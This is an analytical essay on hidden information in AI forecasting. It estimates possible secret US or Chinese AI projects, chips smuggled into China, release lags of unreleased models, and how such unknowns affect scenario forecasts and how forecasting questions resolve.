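The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. The organisers defined this as the range in which participants expected an ideal forecaster with all the available information to land. Such a wide interval suggests participants thought the 34% forecast could change substantially with more information. Their forecasts changed little after discussion.

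The workshop asked who would build the system, not whether outsiders would know about it, so the 34% is not the probability of a secret government lead. A consortium of several companies, for example, would be hard to hide. Participants also gave a 46% chance that a successful government-led project would be under military or intelligence control, which implies about 16% overall. That figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of a secret project, because some military or intelligence projects would be public and the civilian Department of Energy also does highly secret work. The form closest to a secret government programme is the government laboratory, at 4%, which is a forecast for the period up to 2035 rather than an estimate of what exists now.

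The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, which strengthens the argument that the government is running out of time to build the first AIR-10 itself. But faster progress also makes a shock more likely, and participants thought a shock, especially signs that China was catching up, could make the government much more willing to spend money and use the force of law.

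### Whether the US government could already be ahead

A government can be ahead of the public without being ahead of the companies, and the evidence for these two claims is very different.

#### Access to company models

The easiest way for the government to get ahead of the public is to use AI companies' own work, which requires no secret laboratory. One workshop participant thought officials were likely to know a good deal about progress inside American AI companies. The government's interventions over Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 also show that it takes an interest in models before everyone can use them. If officials can use a model two months before the public, and capabilities double every four months, they have a lead of about 1.4-fold (2^(2/4)).

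An agency could train a copy of a company's model on secret data. The result might be better than any public model at analysing intercepts or finding software flaws, but only average at everything else. Such specialised systems seem much more likely than a general-purpose model that outperforms public ones, and they deserve more weight in forecasts of cyber attacks than in forecasts of automated research.

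These interventions are weak evidence about whether the government has a better model of its own. Officials might restrict a commercial model because they have nothing that matches it, or because they have learned from their own model what such systems can do.

#### Chips and money

The government has large computers on secret networks. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, does classified work on nuclear weapons and has about 44,500 processors, each roughly comparable to an H100. In October 2025, the Department of Energy announced another machine, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. These machines slightly weaken the claim by some workshop participants that government laboratories are far behind in computing power. But both machines are publicly known, and physicists and other scientists need much of their computing time.

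Secret spending could pay for a large AI cluster. US intelligence agencies received about $106 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. If each H100-equivalent costs $40,000, including its share of the building, a hidden cluster of 100,000 would cost $4 billion, or about 4% of that budget. Matching a company with a million would cost $40 billion, more than a third of the budget, and many members of Congress and their staff would notice the cuts to other programmes. The chips would also have to come from the same few suppliers that serve the companies. By a rough count, on the order of a million chips worldwide are untraced, which is enough for a secret cluster but too few for a secret programme larger than the whole industry.

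The government's publicly disclosed spending on AI is small compared with private investment. In July 2025, the Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, the four contracts are worth at most 2% of the $40 billion that OpenAI raised that March.

#### Staff

Four workshop participants said that government laboratories trail companies in computing power and especially in talent. Secrecy makes recruitment harder, because many leading AI researchers are foreign citizens who would struggle to get a security clearance. Cryptographers in the 1970s had few employers outside government, whereas AI researchers can earn far more at a company. A large secret project would need dozens of well-known people to leave their jobs and stop publishing, and nobody has reported unexplained departures on that scale.

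This is probably the strongest argument against a hidden lead today, but it could weaken quickly. A government with a copy of a capable enough company model could run thousands of AI researchers that need no salary or clearance. Chips would then be the main limit, and a secret project could start from the leading company's level of progress.

#### What officials do and say

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Its members evidently didn't know of an existing one, but that is only weak evidence that none exists, since even Truman didn't learn the details of the Manhattan Project until he became president.

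The government's purchases are somewhat better evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that an agency has a general-purpose model better than any company's. The probability that the government buys commercial models might be 95% if it has no such model and perhaps 60% if it does, since it might still buy them for routine work or as cover. The contracts then have a likelihood ratio of 0.63 and lower her estimate from 5% to 3.2%. The update is modest because a government hiding such a model would try to act as if it had none. Chips and staff are harder to disguise, so the forecaster should base most of her estimate on those and revise it if either starts to go missing.

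## Missing information about China and other regions

Chips are also the best starting point for estimating how far China can get in AI. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but nobody outside China has a reliable count of the chips they use. They bought some legally from abroad and got others from Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. Smugglers brought in an unknown number, and the companies also rent chips in other countries.

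### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025. This is the median estimate, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate draws on two kinds of evidence. Diversion evidence, mostly from indictments and investigative journalism, shows chips leaving legal supply chains outside China. Resale evidence shows dealers selling them inside China. A smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, so the two kinds of evidence should give roughly the same total.

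For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites, and the missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

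Courts haven't yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore lets the Megaspeed figure vary from zero to all 50,000 chips, and the Supermicro figure from half of the $2.5 billion to all of it. It also assumes that about 80% of what the sources allege is accurate. Finally, it divides the result by its estimate of the share of all smuggling that has been uncovered, which has a median of 25%.

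A rough version of this calculation adds the middle of each range: 106,000 for Supermicro, 56,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for everyone else, for a total of 192,000. Multiplying by 80% leaves 154,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input, has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

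The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by how much each one sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell them. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. It assumed each dealer sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher limit for the months in 2025 when the US blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It then raised the total to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The resulting median is 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

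Epoch AI combined the streams by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging lets a high draw from one stream offset a low draw from the other, so the combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than where either stream's own interval starts. If Epoch AI had instead treated the streams as competing estimates and assigned each a probability, the interval would have started between 180,000 and 230,000 and ended between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

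The narrower interval makes sense if the two streams have unrelated errors. The streams probably share some errors, because both depend on what journalists uncover, and five of the cases appear in both. Nobody knows how many other chips the streams have in common, which also rules out a capture–recapture estimate.

### How much smuggling comes to light

The 25% detection rate is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI's main text gives its 90% interval as 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. Keeping everything else in the rough calculation fixed, the total depends on the detection rate as follows:

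| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Smuggled H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI based the detection rate partly on estimates that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, since catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. These are reasonable arguments against a very low rate, but they don't establish a precise one, because the rates for tax evasion and fraud are themselves estimates of something people hide.

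A single rate also doesn't account for the size of the scheme. Suppose investigators uncover half of the chips in schemes as large as Supermicro's and Megaspeed's, but only 5% of those in small ones. The adjusted 130,000 chips from the two large cases would then imply 260,000 smuggled through large schemes, and the 24,000 from small cases would imply 480,000 smuggled through small ones. Small schemes would account for about two-thirds of all smuggled chips, although they make up only a sixth of the documented amount.

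New information can also easily change the estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used a similar simulation for 2025 and got a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents. The median rose to 312,000 when the newsletter's analyst raised the simulation's lower bound after news of the Supermicro case.

### Earlier estimates and mismatched trade records

The best-known earlier estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation covered smuggling through shell companies that re-export small batches and through cloud providers set up as fronts for large orders. As a separate check, the researchers found 132 listings for banned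 chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, the quantities implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

CNAS's 140,000 shouldn't be set against Epoch AI's 660,000, because it covers one year instead of two and counts chips without adjusting for their power. For the same year and in the same unit, the estimates are much closer:

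| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Much of the remaining difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that a larger share were H100s and H200s rather than older A100s. For 2025, it assumes more of the newer Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does. The agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers' sales from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the error affects all three estimates.

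Trade records provide more independent evidence. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An exporter breaking the rules has good reason to mislabel a shipment when it leaves Malaysia, but the buyer has less reason to lie when it arrives, since selling the servers' chips isn't illegal in China.

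At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. At black-market prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, it would buy 90,000 to 120,000. In either case, a single route would account for a substantial part of Epoch AI's total.

The mismatch doesn't prove smuggling. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how they classify goods, whether they include freight costs, and how they treat goods passing through a free-trade zone. Some of the servers may not contain restricted chips. The mismatch also leaves out any shipment that smugglers mislabel at both ends or route through another country, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on smuggling.

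Investigators can directly trace far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips. C4ADS counted only chips that documents mention explicitly and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

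Seizures are small too. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million, falsely declared as electrical components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* values all seizures linked to the same group at over $25 million. That is less than 1% of the $3.2 billion gap, although the gap covers earlier years.

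A single find can still confirm a route by which banned chips reach China. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre, and that the Taiwanese company that had assembled it traced the serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia. The rack is equivalent to only about 180 H100s, so finding it is almost no help in estimating the total number of banned chips in China.

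### An upper limit from counting every chip

Another approach is to start with all the AI chips in the world and subtract those whose owners are known. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten give a world total of 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They call the units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

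If the traced chips are where their owners say, all the smuggled ones must be among the other 3.36 million. Even if every one of those were in China, Chinese companies would own about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, or 22% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has about 5 million. So even without knowing detection rates, a forecaster can reject the idea that smuggling has given China as much computing power as the big American companies combined.

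The true amount should be well below this limit, because smaller companies with nothing to hide own much of the 3.36 million. The limit also leaves out some chips, because Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk's figures for Alibaba, Cambricon and other Chinese designers add about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise the limit to 4.7 million.

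Hidden production at Huawei could also raise it, but probably not by much. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Huawei actually made twice that amount, the hidden half would be less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

Errors in the world total matter more. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which inflated both that category and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China. An error of that size is 5% of the world total but 30% of the 3.36 million left after subtraction. Any estimate made by subtracting one large number from another has this weakness, because the remainder includes the errors in both.

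### What the uncertainty is worth in months

Epoch AI says the documented 300,000 is about a quarter of what China obtained through legal imports and domestic production, which implies that those two sources supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the smuggled chips gives China between 1.5 and 2.8 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months worldwide. At that rate, growing from 1.5 to 2.8 million takes

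9 × log₂(2.8 / 1.5) ≈ 8 months.

| What the forecaster counts | China's total (H100-equivalents) | Growth beyond 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips | 1.2 million | 0 months |
| Plus the low smuggling estimate | 1.5 million | 3 months |
| Plus the median | 1.9 million | 6 months |
| Plus the high estimate | 2.8 million | 11 months |

A forecaster who ignores smuggling therefore underestimates China's computing power by about six months of growth if Epoch AI's median is right.

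The conversion assumes that China's stock of chips grows as fast as new sales do worldwide. The stock has probably grown more slowly, since Epoch AI finds that China's share of the world total has fallen. If the stock doubles every 12 months, the same range equals about 11 months. The 1.2 million figure is also uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates 460,000 H100-equivalents from legal imports and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers, nearly 1.4 million in total. Using that total raises both ends of the range but hardly changes its width in months.

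The conversion also treats all H100-equivalents as equally useful. Huawei's chips may not perform as well as their specifications suggest, and Nvidia won't repair smuggled chips. But the H20's large memory bandwidth makes it much better at running finished models than its H100-equivalent rating implies. Eight months' worth of chips is not equivalent to eight months of AI progress, because progress also depends on algorithms, data and staff.

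#### Rented computing power

Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres, which is generally legal under US rules. ChinaTalk estimates that they have access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way (range 0.6 to 1.8 million). It asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power goes to companies based in China, and none would say.

Adding the two estimates' low ends and then their high ends puts China's access at between 2.1 and 4.6 million H100-equivalents, a range equal to about ten months of growth. This range is somewhat too wide, since the two estimates are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. The accounting limit also doesn't apply to rented chips, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to their owners. A chip that Oracle owns and a Chinese company uses counts as Oracle's.

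ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader replied that Chinese rules on exporting users' data are probably a bigger obstacle. At least one company seems to have avoided the delays by flying its data abroad. Fortune (2025) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers took hard drives full of data to Malaysia to build models on Nvidia servers there, and planned to take the finished models home.

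ChinaTalk's overall estimate, including rented chips, is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague who estimated it from the computing power Chinese models need got almost the same figure. They compared results only afterwards, so the match is encouraging, but the range is so wide that it could easily be luck.

Another reader cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. This figure is hard to interpret because it could refer to 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit. If the figure refers to 16-bit, the total is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the low end of the range for chips inside China. If it refers to 8-bit, the total is about 0.8 million, which is less than legal imports and domestic production alone.

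### What open Chinese models reveal

Capability is easier to observe than computing power because many of China's best models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

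This compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, but the scores of individual models suggest a similar gap. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later, scored 159.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Moonshot was at least five months behind on this index. The margins of error are wide, and those of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap.

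Outsiders can also estimate the computing power used to train open models more reliably. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of training text, and developers of open models usually publish both the parameter and token counts. Epoch AI calls its estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese model, "likely". It calls its estimate for the American model GPT-5, which is 11 times as large, "speculative".

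If H100s run at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, about 2,800 of them could complete Kimi K2.5's final training run in two months. Even the low estimate of China's chips is over 500 times that number. The country's total therefore matters little for whether a Chinese company can train a model of this size. It matters more for how many experiments companies can run, how many customers they can serve, and whether they can attempt much larger models.

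#### The surprise at DeepSeek

Many people learned how little they knew about AI in China from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. In January 2025 it released R1, an open model that was close to OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, after investors noticed DeepSeek's claim that the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, cost only about $5.6 million on 2,048 chips.

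Most of the evidence was public. DeepSeek's V3 paper, published a month earlier, stated that the $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Chinese business journalists had reported in 2023 that High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, owned about 10,000 A100s. A forecaster who read these sources could have expected a strong model, though perhaps not R1's exact performance.

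DeepSeek's total stock of chips was less clear. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it couldn't talk about because of export controls. He gave no proof, and others disputed the number. But it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's paper, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one training run. Some people took the small run as evidence that export controls had failed, and others took the larger figure as evidence that DeepSeek had lied about its costs. Both groups confused the number of chips used in one run with the number the company owned.

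#### Whether China's best models are secret

Public models provide little evidence for some people's suspicion that China publishes its second-best work and keeps the best hidden. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which customers can use but not download, scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index in spring 2026, below the open model Kimi K2.6.

Chinese companies presumably have better models that they haven't released yet, but so do American ones. The real gap between the two countries is the gap between their released models, plus the time American companies hold models back, minus the time Chinese companies do. If China's released models are four months behind and American companies hold models back for four months, Chinese companies would have to hold theirs back for eight months to be level. Waiting that long would badly hurt a company trying to win customers from larger American rivals. If Chinese companies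 wait only one month, they are seven months behind.

A secret government project would not lose customers by hiding its models, so chips are a better guide to whether one exists. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, one of the largest American models of 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Doing that in three months would take about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or between 6% and 11% of all the AI chips in China. The government could perhaps gather that many, but Chinese companies would notice the shortage, and satellites would probably detect a single site of that size. A project with training methods ten times more efficient would need only 16,000, which would be much easier to hide.

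A secret Chinese general-purpose model far ahead of the public ones therefore seems unlikely. Specialised secret models are more plausible, as they are in the United States. A secret general-purpose model would seem more likely if China's total turned out to be near the top of the range, or if leading researchers at Chinese companies stopped publishing.

### Monitoring Chinese-language sources

People can notice that researchers have stopped publishing only if they were already following their work. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that observers in the United States and Europe had done almost no systematic research on advanced AI in China, particularly with sources in Chinese. The team, based at CSET, used public material to build a database of people, institutions and projects. It included work at about 30 organisations, chosen for their standing,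 achievements, published research and stated aims.

The database was a starting point for a "watchboard", a system for following chosen indicators and looking for warning signs. The researchers tracked conventional machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers. Covering all three reduces the risk that analysts see only the kind of progress they expect, but it leaves less time for whichever approach turns out to matter.

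Reading the originals also prevents misunderstandings caused by translation. Chinese researchers often say they are working on *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators may render as "artificial general intelligence". After examining hundreds of documents, Hannas and colleagues concluded that the phrase refers to broadly capable AI, which may or may not match human intelligence. A forecaster who saw only the English term could think a laboratory's stated goal was far more ambitious than it was.

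The method depends on knowing which institutions to examine, and a list from 2022 could not have included DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. The researchers acknowledged that they might have overlooked an important development in a provincial laboratory, or one "hiding in plain sight".

The evidence available to foreign forecasters also depends on what China lets them read. In 2023, CNKI, the country's main academic database, cut off foreign access to some of its collections. Analysts who count Chinese papers therefore need to record which sources they could search each year, so that they don't mistake a loss of access for a drop in research or the start of a secret project.

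### Regions that publish little

Some researchers try to fill the gaps in information about China. Most other countries get less attention, and analysts often leave out what nobody has measured. The Federal Reserve (2026) charts AI computing clusters using Epoch AI's data and labels its Chinese figures as lower bounds. It omits China from its chart of clusters planned through 2030 because too little is known about Chinese projects. The labels make this clear, but anyone who treats the sum of that chart as a world total is counting China's planned clusters as zero.

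Such omissions have a limited effect on estimates of total computing power. *Geopolitics of AI* lists Epoch AI's customs-based estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Leaving out China entirely would make the world total 10% too low, which is less than two months of growth if computing power doubles every nine months. If the remaining 18% were really twice as large as reported, the total would be too low by about two months of growth.

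Missing information can distort estimates for individual countries much more than the world total. When smugglers move chips through Malaysia to China, a count based only on imports overstates Malaysia's computing power and understates China's, but the world total stays the same. Forecasters can mostly ignore this kind of error when estimating when the first very powerful AI system will exist, but they need to account for it when estimating which countries could build it.

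Missing regional data affects estimates of how many people use AI more than it affects chip counts, because users are spread much more widely than chips. Companies' records cover only the places where they have customers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, for example, so its data can't show how people there use AI. Suppose surveys find that 20% of people use AI in countries with 60% of the world's population, and there are no data for the rest. The global share could be anywhere from 12%, if nobody in the other countries uses AI, to 52%, if everyone there does. Assuming 20% everywhere would probably give too high an estimate, since countries without surveys tend to be poorer and have worse internet access.

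Counts of AI incidents, in which AI causes or nearly causes harm, are usually too low when information from some regions is missing. Public incident databases rely heavily on news reports, many of them in English. Suppose two regions each have 100 incidents a year, and a database picks up 60 from the first and 10 from the second. The second region looks six times safer. If its incidents then double while the first region's stay the same, the true total rises 50%, from 200 to 300, but the database count rises only 14%, from 70 to 80. A forecaster who relied on the database would miss most of the increase and couldn't tell from the count alone that reporting was the problem.

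## Putting hidden inputs into a scenario forecast

A scenario forecast needs a value for everything that affects its dates, including China's chips, the models companies haven't released and any projects nobody has found. Leaving one of these out usually means setting it to zero. Published forecasts handle this problem differently, and some make their assumptions much easier to see than others do.

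### Hidden inputs in AI 2027 and AI 2040

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) draws on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. It tells one detailed story with two endings, so each hidden input has a single value for most of the story. The leading company, a fictional firm called OpenBrain, keeps its best research agents for its own use. It has Agent-3 by March 2027 but releases only a smaller version to the public, in July. This lag of about four months is similar to the real one for Claude Mythos Preview.

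A reader who expects a ten-month lag can't tell from the story what else would change. The date is also easy to misread. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later.

The assumptions about China are easier to check, because the AI Futures Project explained them in a blog post. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expected those shares to hold through 2027, with smuggling continuing at about the same rate. It also assumed that in 2026 China would start gathering two-thirds of its chips into one national project. That project would have 10% of the world's computing power, compared with 15–20% for the leading American one, and would stay three to six months behind.

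A roughly correct forecast is weak evidence that its hidden inputs were correct. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind, so the forecast of China's lag was only slightly too short. But the paper also put the American advantage in computing power at roughly 16 to one, instead of the five to one the forecasters had assumed. If computing power doubles every nine months, the difference between those ratios equals 15 months of growth. Chips may matter less to the lag than the forecasters thought, or something else may have made up for the shortage, such as the American help that 80,000 Hours thinks China depends on. The 16-to-one ratio is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's customs-based shares imply about seven to one.

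The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* mainly recommends policies, but the group regards its account of their effects as a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, so the outcome depends heavily on whether either could cheat. A supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario puts the world total at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so China's covert share would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000.

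The range describes how large a project China could build if it tried, not how likely it is to try. It also depends on the US carrying out the plan's policies competently. Under the actual export controls, Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was about 3% of the world total, about twice the 1.4% at the top of the range, though smugglers had more than a year and left some evidence. The range is an 80% interval, so the forecasters give a one-in-five chance that the true share lies outside it, and 1.4% is not their worst case.

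Another hidden input in AI 2040 is how much a project could make up for missing chips with better algorithms. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has. The forecasters expect the covert project to fall far behind because computing power drives so much of the progress. Ideas spread more easily than chips, so their plan slows work on algorithms and lets most progress come from adding computing power.

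In the discussion after the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, one critic expected researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous. Another proposed dismantling the industry that makes AI chips. A member of the group replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips might then gain a real strategic advantage, and that the group had tried to model such "black sites" but the outcome wasn't obvious either way. The second critic was less worried, and thought it over 70% likely that spies would uncover a covert project in a world that had dismantled the industry.

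In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still substantially uncertain. He would like people to write scenarios that keep the general plan but change some assumptions, which would show readers how much each one matters.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its scenarios from assumptions rather than from a story. It listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. Each factor is either true or false, which gives 512 combinations. The team discarded the implausible and less relevant ones and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

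One of the nine factors is that AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. It counts as true even if nobody has used the agents. If a company had such agents and kept them secret, officials would presumably behave as though the factor were false. To represent this case, the team would need another true-or-false factor for what the public knows, which would double the number of combinations to 1,024.

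Expert panels usually let each member decide privately how to account for secrets. For example, the wide intervals from the workshop on a US-led project don't show which missing facts the participants had in mind. An organiser could find out by naming a hidden state, such as a covert project, and asking participants for the three inputs to the mixture formula: the probability of that state, the forecast if it holds, and the forecast if it doesn't.

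### What counts as arrival

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has asked when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". If a company devised and tested one without announcing it, the question would stay open. Forecasters who answer are therefore predicting both what companies will be able to build and what they will disclose.

A company can also announce a system before releasing it. thezvi, in *AI #192*, complains that Google announced a model called Gemini 4 Carbon, with a leading score on a new benchmark index, before anyone outside the company could use it. A forecasting question about announcements could have resolved while one about public access was still open.

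The wording can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a capability threshold is six doublings of the time horizon away and each doubling takes four months, so the trend points to a public announcement in 24 months. The forecaster uses a bell curve for the date, centered on 24 months with a standard deviation of 8 months. An announcement within 18 months would be at least 6 months early, or 0.75 standard deviations, which has a probability of 23%.

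If a company reaches the threshold L months before announcing it, then it will have done so internally by month 18 whenever the announcement comes by month 18 + L. The probability of that is

Φ((L − 6) / 8),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With an internal lead of four months, and another three months between announcement and release, the same beliefs give three different forecasts:

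| Event within 18 months | Probability |
|---|---|
| A company has the system internally | 40% |
| A company has announced it | 23% |
| Customers can use it | 13% |

Two forecasters who publish 40% and 13% might hold the same view of AI progress but be forecasting different events, so a reader has to check which event each of them meant before comparing their views.

Hidden outcomes also distort forecasters' scores. In the example, by month 18 there is a 23% chance that a company has announced the system, a 17% chance that one has it in secret and a 60% chance that none has it. If a contest asks whether any company has such a system by month 18, and the organisers go by that day's news, there is a 17% chance that they will wrongly record "no".

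One contestant forecasts 40%, and another ignores secret models and forecasts 23%. The first has answered the question correctly, but on the Brier score, where lower is better, she can expect 0.21 and the other contestant 0.18. If the organisers could see inside the companies, she would have the better expected score, 0.24 against 0.27. Contestants who learn from their scores will get better at forecasting announcements, even though the question also covers secret models.

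Organisers can reduce the error by waiting. With a four-month lag, anyone who checked again at month 22 would know the right answer for month 18. Waiting works less well for government secrets, which can last decades.

Cancelling every question that the organisers can't settle may make the problem worse. A leaked document can prove that a secret project exists, but almost nothing can prove that none does, so nearly all the remaining questions would resolve to yes. A contestant who had said 99% every time would then score very well. It is better to ask two questions, one about what a company will have announced by a given date, and one about what existed by that date according to evidence available two years later.

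### Varying the hidden inputs

A forecaster can add hidden inputs to almost any forecast in five steps:

1. State the forecast from public evidence and the exact event it describes.
2. Vary each hidden input alone, over a range she can defend.
3. Vary the inputs together.
4. Find the tipping point for the conclusion that matters.
5. Rank the inputs by what learning them would change.

In the example, the public forecast is a 23% chance of an announcement within 18 months. The probability that someone will have the system by then depends on the release lag. Known lags range from one month to ten, although they are measured from different stages of development. A one-month lag gives a probability of 27%, and a ten-month lag gives 69%.

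There might also be a project she can't see at all. If she gives that a 10% chance and assumes, as the worst case, that such a project would certainly succeed in time, the 69% rises to 72%. The increase is small because the project changes the answer only in cases where no known company would have succeeded. It would add 7 points to the 23% estimate, which assumes no lag.

The public evidence also leaves plenty of room for disagreement. METR's January 2026 figures put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Six doublings would take 17.5 months at the faster rate and 38.6 at the slower one, a difference of 21 months. Varying the lag from one month to ten moves the internal date by only nine months.

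| What the forecaster varies | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Release lag, 1 to 10 months | 27% | 69% |
| Unseen project, 0 to 10% | 23% | 30% |
| Lag and unseen project | 27% | 72% |
| Doubling time, 196 or 89 days | Under 1% | 52% |
| All three | Under 1% | 91% |

In this example, the forecast depends more on how far back the forecaster fits the trend than on anything the companies are hiding. Both doubling times come from published measurements, but she still has to judge whether the recent pace will last. Inside information could help her, as METR's work at Anthropic did, but nobody has information that settles the question.

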